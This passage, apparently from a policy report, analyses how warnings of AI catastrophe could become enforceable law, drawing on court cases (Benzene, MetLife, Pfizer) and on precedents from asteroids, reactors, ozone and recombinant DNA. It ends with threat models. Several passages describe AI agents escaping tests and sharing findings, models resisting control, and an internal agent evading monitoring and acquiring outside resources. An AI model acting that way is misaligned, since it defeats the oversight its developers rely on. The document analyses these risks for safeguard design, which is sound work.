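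Benzene is an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace dangers, cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence about harm at 10 parts per million, but reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe and that industry should have to prove otherwise.

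The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the limit, though no single line of reasoning had a majority. A plurality of four justices read the statute as requiring safe workplaces, which need not be free of all risk. OSHA therefore had the burden of showing a significant risk before setting a limit. The plurality wrote that if the odds are one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well want to reduce the risk.

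The plurality denied that this made OSHA wait for deaths. It said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA had no duty to calculate an exact probability. OSHA could act on the best available evidence without anything close to scientific certainty. It could also require air monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the legal limit, then tighten the limit if the results were bad.

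In this case, OSHA had to show that a significant risk was "more likely than not" to exist, which is much easier than showing that a death was more likely than not to occur. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death can be significant, so the agency only needs to be more than 50% confident that a risk of roughly that size exists.

OSHA lost because it had not tried to make this finding. Industry witnesses had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is about 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is not far from the plurality's own example of a risk worth reducing. OSHA rejected the method behind the estimate but made no finding of its own. The plurality expressly gave no opinion on whether better findings could have justified the limit.

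The other justices disagreed about what the statute meant. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, accused the plurality of ignoring the statute's plain meaning. Justice Lewis Powell would also have required the costs to bear a reasonable relation to the benefits, according to the *Environmental Law Reporter*'s case summary.

The significant-risk test is now settled law for OSHA. A Justice Department brief describes how the labour secretary applied it to cottonseed mills in 1985. Medical experts agreed that the dust was biologically active, and they recommended medical surveillance, partly to find out how large the risk was. The secretary still found too little evidence of a significant risk that stricter exposure limits could reduce. An AI regulator would often face a similar gap between suspicion and proof.

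The Benzene decision interprets only OSHA's statute, so its test would not automatically apply to an AI agency. Congress could write a different test, and the plurality noted that for some toxic substances Congress had required a rule's opponents to prove safety. If Congress copied OSHA's wording, the agency could argue that the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is nearly four times the plurality's one-in-a-thousand example. A company's lawyers would reply that this figure is the median of personal judgements, with nothing like a dose-response curve to support it. Nobody knows which side would win. The agency would probably have an easier case on a smaller harm, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' computers, because it could put the Hugging Face incident in the record.

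### Likelihood and cost in the MetLife case

The collapse of a large financial company is more like an AI catastrophe than benzene exposure, which harms workers one at a time, because a collapse is rare and its damage can spread through the whole economy. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of financial regulators. The council may place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability. In December 2014 it voted 9–1 to do this to MetLife, an insurer that had sent it more than 21,000 pages of material, and MetLife sued.

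In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the council's decision. The council's own guidance committed it to assessing how vulnerable a company was to distress, but for MetLife it assumed distress and studied only the consequences, while insisting that its approach had not changed. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change and gives good reasons, and the council did neither. The ruling on likelihood therefore rests on the council's guidance, and Collyer did not hold that the statute itself requires an estimate of probability.

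Collyer also faulted the council for adding up how much money other firms had at stake in MetLife, such as $30.6 billion in one type of security, without estimating what they would lose, which of them would have to sell assets, or how those sales would destabilise the market. She wrote that predictive judgement "must be based on reasoned predictions". An AI agency with a similar mandate would likewise need to do more than show that a model scored high on a test of hacking skill. It would need to explain how that ability would lead to widespread damage.

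The other ground was the council's refusal to consider what supervision would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to regulate power plants because the agency had treated cost as irrelevant to whether regulation was "appropriate", a word that also appears in the financial statute. She added that billions of dollars in compliance costs might make MetLife more likely to fail, an objection the council had never answered. AI companies could raise a similar objection to a restriction that might weaken defences against the danger it addressed.

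The statute determines whether an agency must weigh costs against benefits. In 1981, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust although the agency had not compared their costs with their benefits. Congress had already decided how to balance the two by requiring the greatest feasible protection.

The council appealed, arguing in its *Brief for Appellant* (2016) that Congress had allowed for the inherent uncertainty of financial crises. It dropped the appeal in 2018, so the decision remains one trial judge's ruling and does not bind other judges.

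The council's policy has gone back and forth since. Its 2019 guidance called for assessing how likely a company was to get into distress, and its 2023 guidance removed that step. A 2026 proposal would restore it, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. The proposal would also require the council to compare costs and benefits before acting, a requirement that another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), connects to the MetLife ruling. The proposal was still not final in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). If Congress left the same point open for AI, the evidence needed to restrict a company could change with each administration.

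### Limits on broad mandates

A legislature that cannot describe a danger precisely may be tempted to let an agency define it. The Supreme Court made this harder in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended a forty-year practice of judges accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may still draw on the agency's experience.

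Congress can still choose to give an agency discretion. If a statute only forbids releasing "dangerous" models, a court will decide what "dangerous" means. If the statute instead tells the agency to define dangerous capabilities by regulation, the court will check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly, but it should not choose the definition itself. This principle is settled, but courts have not yet applied it to a statute of this kind.

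The other limit is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied the doctrine to reject the EPA's plan to move electricity generation away from coal, because the agency had based the plan on a little-used provision. A few months earlier, the Court had blocked OSHA from requiring about 84 million workers to be vaccinated or tested for COVID-19, reasoning that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace dangers but not over public health in general.

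If an existing agency used an old statute to stop companies from training frontier models, it would almost certainly face this objection. A new law that explicitly granted that power would largely avoid it. Lieu's Kill Switch Act, for example, explicitly grants the power to order a shutdown.

Congress must also give an agency some principle to follow. In 1980, Justice William Rehnquist alone thought the benzene statute failed even that requirement. The Court has not struck down a federal law on this ground since 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it again upheld a broad grant of power. Some justices want a stricter rule, so a very vague AI mandate would carry some risk of being struck down.

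### Precaution in European law

European Union law makes it easier to act early because its precautionary principle lets authorities protect people from a danger before scientists have established how large it is. The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic made only by Pfizer that farmers added to animal feed. In 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew permission to use it, fearing that resistance to antibiotics would pass from animals to humans.

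Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the ban during its lawsuit. The court's president refused in 1999, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health. The court upheld the ban in September 2002 (Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002).

The judgment still requires a good deal of evidence. *Precautionary Principle*, a journal article on the case, quotes the judgment's two main limits. Authorities do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real or the harm would be serious, but they may not base a measure on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture without scientific support. They must assess both the probability of harm and its seriousness. In Pfizer's case, the court allowed the ministers to go against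 their own scientific committee's conclusion because they had given scientific reasons of comparable quality.

The Benzene plurality also required more than guesswork but less than certainty. But OSHA had to show that a significant risk probably existed, while the European authorities needed only enough scientific support to take the possibility seriously. An EU rule on containing AI agents would probably meet the European standard, given what happened at OpenAI. Pfizer doesn't settle whether a rule based on the risk of extinction would meet it too. A court might accept laboratory evidence of models resisting control, or it might decide that the step from there to human extinction was still hypothetical.

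### What an auditor needs

Even a rule that courts uphold may be impossible to check. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares AI built for one task with models that can do many. A tool that predicts whether borrowers will repay is fairly easy to test, because the auditor knows what it should predict, can limit the test to loan applications, and can compare its predictions with known outcomes. Another auditor with the same data should get the same result.

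General-purpose models lack these advantages. Nobody can list every use in advance, and a model's success on exam questions may be a poor guide to how it behaves in practice. Lawmakers therefore base rules on properties they can measure, such as the computation used in training. Wang and colleagues think this produces rules that are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and recommend regulating particular uses and their effects instead. That makes sense for lending but works less well for loss of control, which can happen before a model has any customers, as in the Hugging Face attack. An auditor could still check a narrower requirement, for instance that agents in a test cannot reach the internet.

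### When to settle the details

Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, analysed the choice between precise and open-ended laws in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). What matters in his account is when someone works out what the law requires. With a bright-line rule, such as a speed limit, officials do that before people act. With an open-ended duty, such as driving at a reasonable speed, a court or inspector does it afterwards, and drivers have to predict the answer. (Kaplow calls the second kind a "standard", which has nothing to do with a technical standard for testing.)

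A bright-line rule usually costs more to write than an open-ended duty, because officials must study the problem first, but it costs less each time someone applies it. It therefore tends to be better when the same situation comes up often. Suppose a detailed rule on containing AI agents would cost $30 million more to write than a duty to contain them "adequately". If working out what "adequately" means costs companies and inspectors an extra $500,000 each time, the rule pays for itself after 60 uses.

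An open-ended duty is more attractive when situations are rare or vary widely, since officials writing detailed rules in advance would waste effort on cases that never arise. Those enforcing the duty can also consider facts that nobody knew when the law was written. But people may misjudge what it requires, so some will take too little care and others will give up harmless activities to stay safe. Kaplow's calculation includes the harm from those mistakes as well as the legal costs.

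Companies make decisions that affect the risk of AI catastrophe whenever they start a training run, test an agent or give a model access to more computers. For Kaplow's purposes, these decisions are what count, and they are frequent enough to justify some bright-line rules, even though the rarity of catastrophe itself seems to favour an open-ended duty.

No court could enforce an open-ended duty after human extinction, and even after a smaller disaster a ruling would come too late for the victims. Such a duty can still work if an inspector applies it before a model is trained or released. The inspector would have to judge the safeguards without the evidence that an accident provides, and so would need access to records and the power to demand changes.

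Rapid change is a reason to leave some details open. If the containment rule in the example became outdated after a year, it would have to be used 60 times in that year to justify its cost. A legislature could put stable requirements in the statute, such as keeping logs and reporting escapes, and let an agency revise the technical ones. That division is an inference from Kaplow's reasoning, and it works only if the agency can keep up with the changes.

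### "No developer may create an extinction risk"

If a legislature enacted this sentence unchanged, the law would be about as close to the original warnings as a law could be. Its effect would depend on the kind of provision the sentence became.

A law that made it a crime to create a risk of AI catastrophe would probably fail. It sets no level of risk, and "create" might cover a researcher who publishes a useful idea as well as a company that trains a model. It is settled that a criminal law must give fair notice of what it forbids, but it is an inference that this one would not. A court could try to save the law by limiting it to people who knowingly create a substantial risk. The prosecutor would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk existed, while the defence called experts who put it close to zero. A legislature could more safely punish specific acts, such as lying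 to an inspector or disabling a required shutdown system. Those offences would be useful, though someone could avoid committing any of them and still build a system that nobody could control.

The sentence might survive as an agency mandate, because courts have accepted very broad instructions from Congress. The agency's rules would be more vulnerable. A judge might well require the agency to find a significant risk before regulating, as the Benzene plurality required of OSHA, rather than read the sentence as a demand for zero risk. The agency could probably defend a containment rule, but to halt all frontier training it would have to show that Congress had clearly given it that power. Congress could help by stating what evidence the agency needs, whether costs count and which orders it may issue.

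As a licensing condition, the sentence would require the developer to prove that its model creates no extinction risk. Congress can put the burden of proof on the developer, but nobody knows how to prove this. Officials who took the words literally would have to refuse every application, including those for fairly harmless models. If they approved some, a rejected company could ask a court why its model was treated differently. The law would need to specify the tests and the passing results. Officials would then be licensing models that pass those tests, which might miss some dangers.

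**As a statement of purpose**, the sentence is lawful and needs no further detail. A purpose clause normally creates no duty and carries no penalty, so nobody could enforce it alone, but judges sometimes use one to interpret the rest of a statute. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), four justices relied partly on a law's declared purpose to conclude that Congress had limited the attorney general's discretion. Similarly, a clause about extinction might lead a court to read "serious harm" elsewhere in an AI law as including loss of control as well as weapons. Of the four forms, only a statement of purpose could keep all of Coxon's concern in the statute without changing the wording.

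## How earlier warnings became measurable targets

Governments have turned some earlier warnings of very large harms into rules that an official can check. For asteroids, nuclear reactors, the ozone layer and recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms), somebody had to choose something to count or classify in place of the catastrophe itself, often on weaker evidence than people now remember.

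### Asteroids and the 90% goal

In 1980 a group of scientists proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. Astronomers later warned that another large impact could end civilisation, though they couldn't say when. In 1998 NASA, the US space agency, told Congress that within ten years it would find 90% of the near-Earth objects more than 1 kilometre across. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth. An impact by an object that size would have global effects, according to the European Space Agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*.

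In 2005 Congress lowered the size to 140 metres and set a deadline of the end of 2020. Scientists advising NASA later estimated that there were about 25,000 objects of at least that size, and calculated that finding them would remove 99% of the risk from undetected asteroids.

Astronomers can estimate the danger of a large asteroid impact without having seen one. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between an asteroid's size and how often such objects hit. Astronomers can also estimate how many asteroids they have missed. If a new sweep of the sky finds 100 large asteroids and 95 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete.

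NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids above 1 kilometre and an estimated 50 left to find, so NASA has exceeded the older goal. Above 140 metres, it lists 11,373 known and about 14,000 remaining, so roughly 45% have been found. NASA is relying on an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to reach 90% after 10 to 12 years of operation. A shortage of funds raised the telescope's estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). On that schedule, NASA would meet the target that was due in 2020 around the end of the 2030s.

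A precise target therefore did not guarantee the money to reach it. The NASA Office of Inspector General also found that the office in charge had one full-time federal employee. But because the target was a percentage, Congress could see how far behind NASA was. The law also covers only part of the original worry, since finding an asteroid does not stop it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that, according to officials, nobody has a way to deflect one, although in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's course by crashing a spacecraft into it.

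### Reactors and the odds of a meltdown

Reactor engineers had no such record of small events to extrapolate from. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that an accident in which a reactor lost its coolant, its emergency cooling and its containment building could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

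*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to better estimate the likelihood of major reactor accidents, with poor results. In the mid-1960s, one contractor used limited operating data to estimate one major accident in every 500 years of operation. Another estimate, based partly on judgement, ranged from one in 100 million years to one in 10 quadrillion years. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion, and the AEC published none of them.

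Until 1966 the AEC could argue that a reactor's containment building would hold even if everything else failed. Experts then realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through it. The AEC now had to argue that a meltdown was very unlikely, so it needed a believable estimate of the probability. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the Reactor Safety Study.

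Rasmussen's team used fault trees, a method that Bell Labs had developed for missiles. An analyst starts with the accident and asks which combinations of smaller failures could cause it. She then breaks down each of those failures until she reaches parts such as pumps and valves, for which engineers have data. Suppose a reactor overheats only if a main pump and its backup both fail, and each fails once in every 100 times that operators need it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 times. But if a flood also knocks out both pumps once in every 1,000 times, they fail together about eleven times as often.

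Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it had caused arguments before the study. General Electric claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance was less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A single manufacturing defect had disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

The study came out in October 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work that year, announced that a person living near a plant had a one-in-five-billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Fierce criticism led the NRC to appoint outside reviewers, who could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but thought it had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because of poor data and common-cause failures. In January 1979 the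 Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and declared the overall risk figure unreliable. It still let its staff use the method to compare designs and rank possible accidents.

Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident saved the study's reputation because it involved a small coolant leak and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant causes of a meltdown. Rasmussen's team had been more useful in identifying likely causes of an accident than in calculating the total risk.

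The accident also led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to say how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the idea to the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety, which proposed a first set of numbers in 1980. In 1983 the NRC adopted, for a trial period, a limit of one large core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or about one a century for a hundred reactors.

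Under the final policy of 1986, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to people's lives. The NRC turned this into two numerical limits. For people within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first limit is one in two million a year.

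The NRC left the core-melt limit out of the 1986 policy but brought it back in 1990 as a benchmark for judging its own regulations. Engineers now use a similar measure, core-damage frequency. The NRC also decided that these calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, so a plant still has to comply with ordinary rules about equipment and operation. The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation, but it didn't define "large". Staff gave up trying to define it in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the two health limits.

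Nobody can check a one-in-a-million figure by watching a reactor, so a lot depends on who calculates it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the NRC made plant owners do the calculation but set no minimum standards for it. The group also considered the results too optimistic because they left out the spent fuel stored at plants.

### Ozone and tonnes of chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Three years later Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require regulators to act on harms to the ozone layer that they could reasonably anticipate, without waiting for proof. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* credits much of that wording to Radford Byerly, a congressional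 staff member.

Other countries moved more slowly. In 1985 twenty of them signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes. That year British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The loss was much larger than existing models could explain, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

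In September 1987, after nine months of formal talks, governments agreed in Montreal to freeze their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve them by 1999. They multiplied each chemical's weight by a factor for how much ozone it destroys, so a thousand tonnes of CFC-113, which has a factor of 0.8, counted as 800 tonnes. A country's consumption was defined as its production plus imports minus exports, so officials could calculate it from factory and customs records.

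The delegates who signed the treaty on 16 September relied on the theory from 1974 and did not know why the ozone hole had formed. The British team suspected CFCs, but other scientists thought that air currents or the solar cycle might be responsible. Researchers were still flying instruments through the hole at the time of the signing, and their results, which pointed to chlorine from CFCs, came out at the end of that month. People still disagree about how settled the science was, and the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) presents CFCs as the known cause of the hole from 1985.

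Governments could act early partly because industry had an alternative. DuPont, the largest producer, had identified a substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. The treaty also let governments tighten the limits as evidence came in, and in 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000. The amount of CFCs in the air is now falling about as fast as scientists expected, and the ozone hole has stopped growing.

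### Recombinant DNA and laboratory safety

Some biologists feared that a bacterium carrying foreign genes from recombinant DNA experiments might escape and spread disease. They had no accident data and no substance to limit. In July 1974 a committee of leading researchers asked colleagues to pause certain experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether the pause should end.

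They agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment and listed experiments that nobody should do yet:

| Level | Typical precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
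| Low | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals in the safest available bacteria |
| Moderate | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that grow poorly outside it | Copying DNA from primates |
| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics |
| Deferred | None considered adequate | Copying toxin genes, or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens |

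Berg and colleagues admitted that they did not know how likely the dangers were and that estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", but they could still rank experiments by risk. Primate DNA was more likely than fish DNA to contain a hidden virus that infects humans, so it needed stronger containment. They also deferred work with more than 10 litres of culture if the product might be harmful. An inspector could check the culture volume and a laboratory's air locks without knowing the probability of an epidemic.

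The scientists described all these assignments as temporary. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much US medical research, modeled its guidelines on them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The NIH issued those guidelines in 1976 as a condition of its grants, then relaxed them over the following years as research continued without the feared harm. Private companies did not have to follow them. People still argue about the wider lessons of the meeting, at which researchers largely wrote the rules for their own work and left biological weapons off the agenda.

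### How far AI resembles these cases

Among catastrophic risks, asteroid impacts are the least like AI. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* points out that astronomers learn something about how often impacts happen even when they observe none. With enough observations, people who began with different beliefs arrive at the same estimate. The essay argues that this does not happen for AI, where thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky start from different descriptions of the problem.

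*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at Metaculus, defends assigning probabilities to events that are not purely physical. But a good record of predicting AI progress doesn't provide the kind of data available for asteroids, where the same physics governs small and large ones. Regulators could count smaller AI incidents, such as agents breaking out of tests, but they could not safely extrapolate from them to a catastrophe, because next year's models may behave quite differently from this year's.

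Some researchers already apply fault trees to AI, and the method would suit parts of an AI company's safeguards. A company can record how often a filter misses a dangerous request or a monitor misses an escape. The July attack on Hugging Face shows how a calculation based on these rates could go wrong, because the agents shared what they found. Anyone who had treated each agent's escape as independent would have badly underestimated the danger, as with the two pumps in the same flood. Unlike a faulty valve, agents can also search for a way around a safeguard.

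The reactor case may still offer a warning about method. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing the two technologies, notes that nuclear history can offer cautionary lessons even where nuclear policies would not transfer to AI. One such lesson from the Reactor Safety Study is to be wary when the people who run a technology publish a very small estimate of its risk.

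The closest AI parallel to ozone-destroying CFCs is the computation used to train a model, which governments can also count and limit. But while a tonne of CFC-113 destroys about the same amount of ozone whoever makes it, the same amount of computation can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, and better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to poorer countries. It adds that AI develops faster than the problems environmental treaties deal with, involves a wider range of actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The timing of the Antarctic flights suggests the paper overstates the need for consensus. The lack of an alternative technology is probably a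 bigger obstacle for AI. Refrigerator makers could switch to another gas, but nobody sells a substitute that offers the benefits of a very capable AI model without the abilities people fear.

Recombinant DNA research seems the most useful precedent for dangers of unknown probability. Developers who tie stronger safeguards to a model's measured capabilities follow much the same approach as the Asilomar scientists. The 1974 pause was narrower than Jacob Coxon's temporary ban on improving AI capabilities, because it covered particular experiments and led to a meeting to decide what came next.

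The Asilomar scientists had some advantages over AI developers, though. Recombinant DNA had no practical applications in 1975, so scientists gave up little by pausing, whereas AI companies would lose sales to any rival that didn't stop. Biologists could also weaken a bacterium so that it would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, and then test whether it could survive there. AI developers have no equally reliable way to make a capable model unable to operate outside its test environment.

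### Warnings that did not lead to effective rules

All four cases ended in some kind of policy, and studying only warnings that produced measurable targets can't show whether the targets caused the success. A fair sample would also include false alarms and real dangers that governments failed to control.

Nuclear weapons are an example of such a failure. After the Second World War, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb warned of an arms race. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control dangerous nuclear activities, including uranium mining, and inspect countries for violations. No country would be able to use its UN Security Council veto to escape punishment.

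The plan was specific about who would control what. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the two countries had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* treats the plan's failure as a warning against AI proposals that lock in one side's technological lead. A treaty that let American companies keep their most advanced models but barred Chinese companies from building equally advanced ones would invite the same objection.

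Carbon dioxide is closer to the ozone case because governments can estimate emissions in tonnes. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries agreed to numerical limits, but the United States never ratified it and developing countries had no limits. Global emissions from fossil fuels rose by almost half between 1990 and 2010. Governments had a measurable target in both cases, but in 1997 nobody had a replacement for coal and oil as cheap and convenient as DuPont's replacement for CFCs.

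## Turning a warning into a threat model

The scientists at Asilomar could rank their experiments because they could describe how a bacterium might escape from a laboratory and infect someone. Most warnings that AI could cause human extinction come without such a description. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) finds these warnings comparatively vague and sees a lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to a catastrophe. Legislators need those steps because a law can only govern what people and companies do at each one.

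Threat modelling is a method for working them out. AI companies adapted it from cybersecurity and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Chin prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" because "threat" suggests an attacker and some AI dangers don't involve one.

### From an outcome to a point of control

An analyst can build a threat model in six steps:

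1. Name the outcome. "AI misuse" is too vague, whereas "a city has no drinking water for a week" tells the analyst what to explain.
2. List the actors. A lone amateur, a criminal gang and an intelligence service need different amounts of help from a model. When the fear is loss of control, the AI system goes on the list too, along with the people who gave it access to other computers.
3. Trace the causes backwards, asking at each point what must have happened just before. Reactor engineers built their fault trees the same way.
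4. Mark the capability that each step requires. Some steps, such as renting a warehouse, need nothing from AI.
5. Ask what AI adds to the experts and software that the same actor could already hire or buy (its marginal risk).
6. Find where someone could interrupt the sequence, or at least notice it.

Chin describes each danger more briefly, as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a cyberattack, the hazard is a model's ability to hack, the event is the attack, and the consequence might be a power cut. Chin calls this ability a hazard rather than a harm because defenders can use it too.

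Chin also classifies dangers along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether a person or an AI causes it, and whether one agent acts alone or many interact. This helps with choosing safeguards. For example, checking customers' identities makes sense against deliberate misuse, but it does little to prevent a crash caused by several companies' trading programs reacting to one another.

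### Meta's four tests

Meta published a framework for its most advanced models in February 2025 and revised it in April 2026. The framework starts from the outcomes the company wants to prevent, because these change less than the capabilities of its models. The current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers a danger only if it meets four criteria.

The danger must be plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal path to the outcome and describe at least one scenario along it that the company can simulate. This excludes Coxon's warning as he posted it and the argument that a superintelligent AI would defeat people by means they cannot foresee. Nobody can design a test for a scenario they cannot describe. A danger that fails this requirement may still be real, just as a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him.

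It must also be catastrophic, meaning its effects are large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. The July attack on Hugging Face would not meet this test, since the agents took only limited data. Unlike several US texts, Meta's definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, so two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a week-long blackout qualifies.

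The third requirement is that the outcome be "net new", meaning that nobody can already bring it about at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost. This excludes sabotage that a well-funded spy agency could carry out anyway. In the first version, Meta (2025) compared a new model with all "existing tools and resources", which could include AI models already on the market. If each new model made an attack 20% cheaper than the last, no single model would seem to change much, but after ten models the attack would cost about a tenth of its original price.

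The 2026 version avoids this by comparing the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI. Meta measures a model's contribution partly through uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with a control group that doesn't. The problem could still return in these studies, because Meta's definition allows the control group to use existing AI models.

Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people either feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. Meta uses other processes for harms that unfold gradually or that people can partly repair. Ozone loss would probably have failed this test in 1974, because it built up over decades and governments could slow it by limiting CFCs. A legislature has much less reason to set slow harms aside than a company deciding whether to release one model.

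### A criminal group and a power grid

Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to cut off a region's electricity and demand a ransom. The table begins with the blackout and works back to how the group obtained the model.

| Step | What the model would contribute | Who could interrupt or notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The power stays off for days | Little | The utility, with manual controls and spare equipment |
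| The group disables control equipment | Knowledge of industrial systems | The utility, by keeping safety systems off the network |
| It moves from office computers to the control network | Planning a long intrusion and avoiding detection | The utility's security staff, through alerts |
| It gets into an office computer | Finding a software flaw or writing a convincing message | The software maker, through repairs; employees, by reporting the message |
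| It obtains a capable model | Nothing | The developer, by checking customers, refusing requests and guarding the model's weights |

Skilled attackers have done comparable things without AI. Chin gives the example of Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly damaged 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant in 2010. The threat model therefore has to show that AI would let a gang do what used to take far more skill or money. Researchers can test this by asking one team to use the AI model to attack a copy of the network and another team to attack it without AI.

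The exact wording of the scenario determines which attacks count. Meta's 2025 scenario was a break-in to a corporate network with the best available protection, and its most serious category covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a scenario. A model that helped a gang break in might have fallen outside that category if the gang could have hired a human hacker instead. Under the 2026 version, the test is whether the model would "substantially contribute", and the target is assumed to have the protection typical of its kind. The second change matters for utilities because many of them run old equipment that falls short of best practice.

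A regulator can quickly draw requirements from the table. Utilities could have to separate their networks and practise running equipment by hand, software makers could have to repair serious flaws by a deadline, and developers could have to test models for hacking skill. Meta, for example, first gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and gives it harder tests, such as breaking into a simulated company network without setting off an alarm. Allowing ten attempts makes the first test quite cautious, because a model that solves a challenge 13% of the time has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries.

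People still disagree about how much AI helps attackers compared with defenders. But nobody doubts that criminals want money or that some of them attack utilities, and every organisation in the last column already exists. Several requirements would also be "no regret" policies. For example, a separated network is also harder for ordinary hackers to cross.

### An agent inside the company

In the second example, which involves no criminal, a developer uses an AI agent to help with research on its next model, gives it access to many of the company's computers, and then finds that it cannot stop the agent. For this to end in catastrophe, the agent would have to get past the company's monitoring, obtain money or computers outside the company's control, and then do enormous damage that people failed to contain. It would also need a goal that these actions served, and the company would have to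 miss that goal in testing.

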